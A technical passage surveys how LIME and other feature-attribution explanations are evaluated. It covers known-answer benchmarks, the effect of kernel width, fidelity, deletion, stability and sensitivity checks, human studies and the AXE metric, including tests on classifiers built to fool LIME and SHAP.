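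When an explanation doesn't match the reference answer, it can be hard to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. This problem is most serious when the reference answer comes from the data or from human expectations, and it largely disappears when researchers can establish what the model itself uses. They can do this with interpretable models, but those are much simpler than the models people usually want explained. Three other studies tried to keep the answer certain while using image networks of realistic size.

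#### Forcing a model to use a clue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network can do better than chance only by using the alteration. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

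They trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy. For those 70, they measured how much of the total absolute attribution fell inside the region where an alteration could appear. A correct explanation would place close to 100% there. None of the five methods they tested, including LIME, consistently came near that. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image.

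Sampling noise can lower this score even when LIME has found the clue. Suppose an image has 50 patches, one of which contains the watermark and has a true coefficient of 0.5. If the surrogate's output typically differs from the network's by 0.1, then with 1,000 samples each of the other 49 patches gets a random coefficient with an absolute size of about 0.005. These add up to about 0.25, which reduces the watermark's share of the total to 67%. With 16,000 samples, its share would be 89%. A low share can therefore mean that LIME gave too much weight to the wrong patches, or only that the user drew too few samples.

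Zhou, Booth and colleagues found another failure that more samples cannot fix. A network can classify an image as negative because the image has no watermark, so the correct explanation should highlight the empty corner where the watermark would have been. LIME can cover parts of an image but has no good way to add a missing watermark. If covering the empty corner leaves the output unchanged, LIME gives that corner no weight, whatever the kernel width.

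The known answer is also less precise when the network can use more than one source of information. Zhou, Booth and colleagues repeated the test but kept some of the original labels. If 80% of the labels are still correct, a network with perfect accuracy may use both the bird and the alteration. The researchers used Shapley values to calculate that the alteration should receive at least 70% of the credit, but they could not give an exact figure. Many of the explanations fell outside this range.

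#### Setting the weights by hand

*AttributionLab* uses a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, with weights set by hand rather than learned. The network counts the pixels of four colours and predicts the most common one. Pixels of that colour support the prediction, pixels of the other three weaken it, and background pixels have no effect. The sign and relative size of every pixel's influence are therefore known.

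For LIME, only the method of dividing the image into patches was varied. The results were scored with F1, here calculated from the attribution on the correct pixels, with a pass mark of 0.5. With Quickshift, a common superpixel method, LIME passed at 0.5 but failed at a stricter mark of 0.6. With Felzenszwalb, another such method, it failed at 0.5. With the Segment Anything Model, a neural network that outlines objects, it passed at both marks.

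LIME's score depends on how the image is segmented, because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution. About half of the pixels in each coloured shape were reset to the background colour, so even a patch that outlines the shape perfectly is half background. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.6 is therefore close to the highest LIME can reach without patches small enough to separate individual pixels.

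LIME ranked first of eight methods on the pixels that support the winning colour. *AttributionLab* treats only occlusion, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients as methods that return negative attributions, so LIME's first place is not evidence that it gets signs right. As in logistic regression, more pixels of a colour always push the network's prediction in the same direction, so the choice of kernel width matters less than it would if the direction could reverse.

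Its authors then used the known answers to check three popular scores that do not need any. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in order of attribution, and Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels. *AttributionLab* reports how well each score's ranking of the eight methods matched the ranking by known answers:

| Score | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours | Network without this reaction |
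|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The agreement may be even weaker than the values in the middle column, because the correlations calculated from the rankings printed in the paper are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first network. With eight methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

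The paper attributes the weak agreement to extra channels built into the first network. These channels react to any colour outside the design, which imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. The three scores replace pixels with black, which looks almost the same as the dark grey background but activates the channels. On a simpler task, counting white pixels, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00, so a score that works well on one network can fail on another. LIME was not among the methods compared on the simpler task.

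#### Measuring the effect on a trained network

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used trained models and images of artificial bird silhouettes assembled from parts such as wings and a beak. They removed each part in turn and took the resulting change in the network's output as the correct measure of that part's importance. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the network had been trained on images like these. They also made time series from the birds' outlines and built a separate table with three features.

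LIME used 1,500 samples and a kernel width of 0.25 for the images and the table, and 5,000 samples with default tabular settings for the time series. Similarity measures how closely an explanation's division of importance matches the correct one, and a perfect match scores 1. AUC measures how well the explanation separates relevant from irrelevant parts of the input, and a random explanation scores 0.5.

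| Data | LIME's similarity | Place | LIME's AUC | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.293 | last of 6 | 0.932 | first of 6 |
| Time series | 0.442 | second of 5 | 0.646 | second of 5 |
| Table | 0.560 | last of 6 | not measured | |

On the silhouettes, LIME ranked first by AUC and last by similarity. Its patches follow the outline of the bird, so it gives little weight to the background and gets a high AUC. But it divides the importance incorrectly among the parts, which lowers the similarity. A paper that reported only one of these scores could present LIME as the best method or the worst.

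LIME's low score on the table is more likely to come from how the correct answer was defined than from sampling noise. Noise can hardly explain it, because three on/off features have only eight combinations and LIME drew 1,500 samples. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the correct answer by lowering each feature by 0.01 and recording the change in output. This is almost the same as measuring the gradient, so it is unsurprising that the gradient method reached a similarity of 0.980. LIME replaced features with zero instead of lowering them slightly.

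These two changes can rank features in opposite orders. The labels in the table depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2)

At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the sum by 0.49, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.18. But the slope is 0.12 for x₁, whose curve has almost levelled off, and 0.28 for x₂. So x₁ looks more important than x₂ when importance is measured by removing a feature completely, but less important when it is measured by making a small change.

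### Does a good kernel width carry over to an unknown model?

These benchmarks offer little help to users choosing a kernel width for their own models, because none of the results above compares LIME's scores at several widths. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation, Carmichael and Scheirer kept the default, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues fixed the width in advance. Kopper did compare several, and found that the range of good widths became much narrower when the simulated data had two thresholds instead of one.

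A kernel width that works well for one model may fail for another. Suppose LIME explains f(x) = sin(ωx) at x = 0 with evenly spread samples and the library's kernel, and the user wants the local slope. With unlimited samples, LIME recovers a fraction exp(−ω²s²/2) of that slope at width s. At s = 0.3, it recovers 96% of the slope for ω = 1, 67% for ω = 3, and 1% for ω = 10.

Dividing the width by ten would restore the 96% for ω = 10, but the narrower kernel would need about ten times as many samples to keep the same effective sample size. The same ratio of kernel width to the distance over which the output changes gives the same result in these models. To set the width from that ratio, a user would have to know the distance, and would therefore already know a good deal about the model.

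Carmichael and Scheirer similarly argue that the most faithful settings would have to come from the black-box model itself. They also argue that an explanation method that does badly on simple additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. That is reasonable, but in their own results the type of model was a poor predictor of how hard it was to explain. LIME's error was lower for the neural network than for the GAM on all three datasets where they tested both, although the two models combined the same groups of features.

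*AttributionLab* draws a stricter conclusion. A single failure disproves the claim that a method works for every model in a class, but a pass on one model does not show that it works for the others. Failures that come from LIME's own procedure are the most likely to recur on other models. For example, LIME cannot add a missing watermark to any image, and it gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution in any network. A failure caused by a kernel width too large for one curve may not recur on another.

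Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before developers explain their actual model. For a hospital's scan classifier, a developer could randomise the labels, add a small mark to the scans labelled positive, train a second network of the same type, and check whether LIME finds the mark. Repeating the check at several widths and sample counts would show at which settings LIME fails to find it. The dry run uses the same kind of image, the same patches and the same distance measure as the real task, so it is more relevant than a benchmark on coloured shapes.

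Still, the second network has learned to detect a mark, while the original may combine many faint indications of disease across the scan. LIME settings that miss an obvious mark are poor choices for the original network, but even those that find it may give a weight with the wrong sign to a feature whose effect depends on the rest of the image.

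## Can an explanation be checked without a known answer?

A dry run with randomised labels tests LIME on a second network, but nobody has a reference attribution for the model the user wants to explain. Researchers have developed checks that need only the model's outputs, repeated explanations or people's opinions. Each check tests for one property, which a wrong explanation can also have.

### Local fidelity on fresh samples

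The most direct check is to draw new altered inputs around the explained one and calculate R² between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. The samples need to be new because the LIME library calculates its R² on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate. If an image has 140 patches and LIME draws 150 equally weighted samples, a surrogate without a ridge penalty would average an R² of about 0.94 even if the model's outputs were pure noise. On new samples, its R² would be far below zero.

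A high R² on fresh samples means that the surrogate predicts the model's outputs well for inputs like those samples, but individual coefficients can still be wrong. Suppose a model computes 10·z₁ − 0.5·z₂, and an explanation gives coefficients of +10 and +0.5, so the second has the wrong sign. If each feature is on in half of the samples, the explanation still has an R² of 0.99 with the best intercept, because z₂ causes so little of the variation in the output.

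A correct explanation can also fit the model poorly. For the shape detector that needs four visible patches, LIME at very large widths assigns each patch exactly its Banzhaf value, but the surrogate's R² is only 0.27. On the unaltered image, the surrogate outputs 0.31 and the detector outputs 1.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, require a surrogate to reproduce the model's output exactly at the explained input, and report that LIME systematically doesn't. LIME sometimes had lower error than their own methods on sampled inputs, which they attribute to LIME not having to match that output. They also took altered inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the original, and measured how far the model's output on them was from its original prediction. LIME did worse than their methods on this measure, but their methods are designed to minimise it.

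The choice of where to place the test samples determines which explanation scores better, as it does when the width is tuned on fresh samples. For the cubic model at x = 0, the slope of −2.25 has an R² of 0.93 on normally distributed test samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, but −0.26 if the standard deviation is 2. The slope of +9 has an R² of −22 on the first set and 0.46 on the second.

An explanation can also change while R² stays nearly the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after sorting numerical inputs into bins. With three bins of equal width, LIME's attribution for age changed by more than it usually varies between runs, but the median R² barely changed. Switching on LIME's own binning raised the median R² to 0.620. The higher R² reflects a better fit to a different set of features, so it doesn't show that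 the attributions became more accurate.

### Deleting and restoring the top features

Another family of checks uses only the ranking of the features. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define two common ones for a text of L words:

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its l top-ranked words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(only the l top-ranked words)]

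Both sums run from l = 0 to L. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting important words lowers the output quickly, and low sufficiency, because a few important words nearly restore the output.

The model gives the review "not good" a 0.80 probability of being negative. That probability is 0.60 for "not" alone, 0.10 for "good" alone and 0.50 for empty text.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
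|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "good" first | 0.17 | 0.33 |

LIME ranks "not" first, and both checks support this. But LIME ranks the words in the same order at both kernel widths tried earlier, so these checks, like recall, can't help a user choose between the widths.

Different checks of this kind can also favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. They score three explanations by removing or keeping the two top-ranked features, and by infidelity, here the average squared gap between a feature's attribution and the effect of removing that feature alone.

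| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one check. The last explanation scores best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one alone lowers the model's output by at most 2, but removing both lowers it by 19.

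Some checks instead correlate the attributions with the effects of altering single features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score of this type, which runs from −1 to 1. Zhou and Shah's version correlates the ranks. Leave-one-out scores 1.00 on it by construction, and LIME scores 0.53. Since LIME approaches leave-one-out as its kernel narrows, tuning the width on this score would tend to favour narrow kernels, regardless of what the reader wanted to know.

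A score should be compared with the score of a random ranking. Zhou and Shah also tested a check that restores words from least to most important and measures how steadily the output rises. Random rankings scored 0.60 and LIME 0.34. A good ranking restores the decisive words last, so the output probably stays flat until then, while a random order raises it gradually. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the deletion score for LIME's explanations of an XGBoost model was 0.622 after removing three features and 0.620 after removing 82. SHAP's rankings scored about the same throughout, so the score can't be used to tell a good ranking from a bad one on this model.

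#### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Deletion requires a substitute for the missing feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that on natural data the substitute can create artefacts or inputs unlike any in the training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, not because the feature mattered. *AttributionLab*'s deletion scores had this problem with black pixels. The choice of substitute can also determine how features are ranked, as it does for x₁ and x₂ in the earlier three-feature model.

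*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts a removal test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. The bird silhouettes with missing parts nearly meet this condition, but most models explained with LIME do not.

ROAR deletes the top-ranked features from the training data as well, then trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. Shanklin and colleagues leave it outside their framework because it changes the model. The new model was trained on inputs with the gaps, but it is not the model the explanation describes. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that gives all the credit to the first column is correct. But when that column is deleted, the new model can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test.

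### Explanations built to score well

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measured quality, the best explanation would be the word ranking that optimises them. Zhou and Shah searched for that ranking. Their program tries each word as the most important, then adds one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step, until it has ranked the whole sentence. They tested it on a sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words.

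| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, and LIME took 4.8. Keeping only one partial ranking cut the search time to 0.4 seconds and still gave a difference of 0.697.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it, so a search might exploit odd outputs on broken sentences, whereas LIME averages over many of them. Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. Their rankings kept their lead when they added random noise to the order of the words, and mostly did well on other deletion scores. They recommend using the search in practice, and argue that definitions of a good explanation and scores for evaluating one are interchangeable.

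The other deletion scores are weak support because they rest on the same idea. Tests with planted words are more independent, and their results were mixed. When Zhou and Shah added a telltale sentence to positive reviews only, 92% of the planted words were among the search's top-ranked words, compared with 84% for LIME. When they added sentences to both classes, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME.

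Optimising the score is acceptable if the reader wants exactly what the score measures, such as the words whose deletion changes the prediction most. The search doesn't replace LIME for a reader who needs effect sizes, because it returns only a ranking.

### Agreement between runs

Rerunning LIME with new seeds measures its random error. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) scores ten runs with this formula:

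stability = 1 − (1/K) · Σ ‖wₖ − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

Here wₖ is the list of coefficients from run k, and w̄ is the average of these lists over all K runs. If two runs give (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1), the average is (0.5, 0) and the stability is 0.8, which is fairly high even though the second coefficient changed sign. A program that returned (1, 0) for every input and every model would have a perfect stability of 1.

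Ordinary LIME can come close to this extreme. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), LIME's stability was often nearly 1, but its fidelity on California house prices was only 0.297. The paper attributes much of the stability to LIME's inflexible surrogate. A surrogate based on a neural decision tree was slightly less stable but reached a fidelity of 0.960.

Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use it as one of four measures, but warn that a shared explanation need not be true to the network. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both learn from images in which some patches are replaced with a substitute colour. If the network reacts to that colour, both methods can go wrong in the same way.

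### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

If two inputs are nearly identical, a reader might expect nearly identical explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions, and x′ ranges over inputs within a distance ε of x. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their attributions differ by 0.3, the ratio is 3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and used Bayesian optimisation to look for the largest ratio. They allowed 40 explanations per search for LIME and SHAP, which are slow, and 200 for other methods. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which makes LIME and SHAP look more stable, but they were still less stable overall than gradient-based methods. On handwritten digits, LIME was among the methods whose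 explanations changed most under small amounts of noise.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the network's probability for that breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map changed markedly. The map may still be correct, because a function's slope can change sharply while its value barely moves. For example, 0.001 · sin(1000x) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope swings between +1 and −1 over a distance of about 0.003. A method that reports this slope correctly will fail a check that requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't. They suggest that a developer looking for faults may want to see the unstable influences, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the stable ones.

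An inaccurate explanation can also pass a sensitivity test. For the earlier curve sin(10x), a kernel width of 0.03 recovers nearly all of the local slope and a width of 0.3 almost none. Where the slope changes fastest, the sensitivity is about 96 for the accurate explanation and 1.1 for the inaccurate one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related result for C-LIME, which adds normal noise. Its upper limit on the sensitivity is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise. Choosing the width with the lowest sensitivity would therefore favour wide neighbourhoods.

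*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found the same conflict in trained models. Of the three methods tested, LIME gave the least robust explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes, but also the ones closest to the known answers.

With LIME, the measure also includes sampling noise. If a coefficient has a standard error of 0.006, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.008. Dividing that difference by a distance of 0.01 between inputs gives a ratio of 0.8, and a distance of 0.001 gives 8, even if the true attribution is constant. Measuring sensitivity to the input therefore requires enough samples to make this noise negligible.

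### Human judgement

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions about a model. They used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a second version trained with many such words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each version of the test, saw explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most correctly chose the second version, and they did better with LIME than with explanations produced by deleting words one at a time.

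In another experiment, workers marked words in LIME's explanations that the original classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, repeating the process over three rounds. The first round had ten workers, and the third ended with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had no training in machine learning and averaged 3.6 minutes per round.

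The best-known experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
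| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These experiments are good evidence that LIME can expose a flaw people would recognise, but weaker evidence that people can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. In the husky experiment, a picture with the snow highlighted by hand, without using the model, would probably have had the same effect. The experiment also had no control group that saw the predictions twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

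Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites studies in which users tended to believe the algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. If a network identifies huskies by the snow in the background and a faulty explanation highlights the dog's face, the explanation will look right. Galinkin warns that developers may choose models and methods by how pleasing the explanations are.

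A more demanding test is whether people can use an explanation to complete a task. In one study that Galinkin describes, participants edited hotel reviews to lower a language model's confidence without changing what a human reader would understand. The coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate the language model across all reviews helped them do this, but LIME's explanations did not.

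### AXE: can the top features predict the output?

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, base their check on the idea that an explanation should help people predict what a model will do. They want a check to satisfy three principles:

- **Local contextualisation.** When the explained input changes, the check should not always prefer the same explanation.
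- **Model relativism.** The same applies when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

AXE checks explanations of yes/no predictions on tabular data. For each row of the dataset, it takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It then finds the k other rows closest to that row on those features alone, and uses the model's predictions for them to guess the model's prediction for the original row. The score is the share of correct guesses across the dataset. To avoid choosing n, a user can repeat the procedure for every n and take the area under the curve of score against n.

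Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts 1 if X₁ is positive and ignores X₂. For the point (2, 2), the nearest rows on X₁ come from the two right-hand clusters, and the model predicts 1 for all of them, so an explanation that names X₁ scores 1. The nearest rows on X₂ come from the two upper clusters, and the model predicts 0 for half of them, so an explanation that names X₂ scores about 0.5.

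They compare this with PGI, a check that adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in output. Adding noise to X₂ never changes the prediction. Adding noise to X₁ changes it only if the noise moves the point across the boundary, which is 2 units away. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, this happens about three times in 100,000, so the right and wrong explanations get almost the same score. At a standard deviation of 2 it happens 16% of the time, but many of the altered points then lie between the clusters, where there are no data. The user has to choose the noise width, which is the same problem as choosing LIME's kernel width.

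#### The experiments

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models use a protected feature, such as race or sex, to decide real cases, but behave differently on the artificial samples the explanation methods use. LIME or SHAP then ranks a harmless "foil" feature as the most important.

The tests covered ten such models, based on data about credit, reoffending and crime rates. For each, Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a foil. The true explanations had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765, so AXE identified the true ones every time. PGI failed for three models. PGU, which measures how little the prediction changes when noise is added to the unimportant features, failed for seven.

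They then compared the checks on four datasets, using seven explanation methods, including one that produced random explanations. AXE gave broadly similar results with one, three, five and nine neighbours. PGI and PGU both ranked the random explanations surprisingly high.

#### What the score leaves open

AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output in the data, but a feature can do that even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the cluster data had a third feature that was an exact copy of X₁. An explanation that credited the copy would be false, because the model ignores it, but it would also score 1. A lender whose model uses race could exploit this by presenting an explanation that credits a postcode closely tracking race. The foils in the experiments were easier to catch because they were much weaker predictors of the decisions than the protected feature was.

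A correct explanation can also score badly. If the model predicted 1 only when X₁ and X₂ had the same sign, neither feature alone would predict the model's output, so with n = 1 every explanation would score about 0.5. With n = 2, every explanation would score 1. If a model gives 95% of rows the same prediction, almost any feature scores about 0.95.

Because AXE ignores the sign and size of attributions, it gives the same score to every kernel width that selects the same top features. For the cubic model, whose only feature is x, all widths would score the same, even though the attribution ranges from −3 to large positive values. AXE also has its own neighbourhood, which depends on k and, when n is larger than 1, on how the user scales the features.

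The on-manifold principle suits only some questions. For example, a check that never alters an input can't show what would happen if a word were removed.

### Which errors can the checks rule out?

A failed check is often more informative than a passed one. If R² drops sharply on fresh samples from the same neighbourhood, the surrogate has overfitted the samples it was trained on. If a coefficient changes sign between seeds, the user can't rely on its sign without more samples. If deleting the top-ranked features changes the output no more than deleting random ones, the user can't rely on the ranking to predict the effect of that kind of deletion.

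A user can also turn the explanation into a specific prediction and query the model to test it. For the cubic model at x = 0, the slope of −2.25 predicts that increasing x from 0 to 0.2 will lower the output by 0.45. The output actually falls by 0.59, so the direction is right and the size roughly right. If x increases to 2, the slope predicts a fall of 4.5, but the output rises by 2. This one query is enough to rule out the explanation for changes of that size.

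The user still has to decide which changes to test, and the purpose of the explanation sometimes settles this. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile, which in the researchers' example was at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. They found no equally clear rule for dividing the added risk between factors that raise it only in combination.
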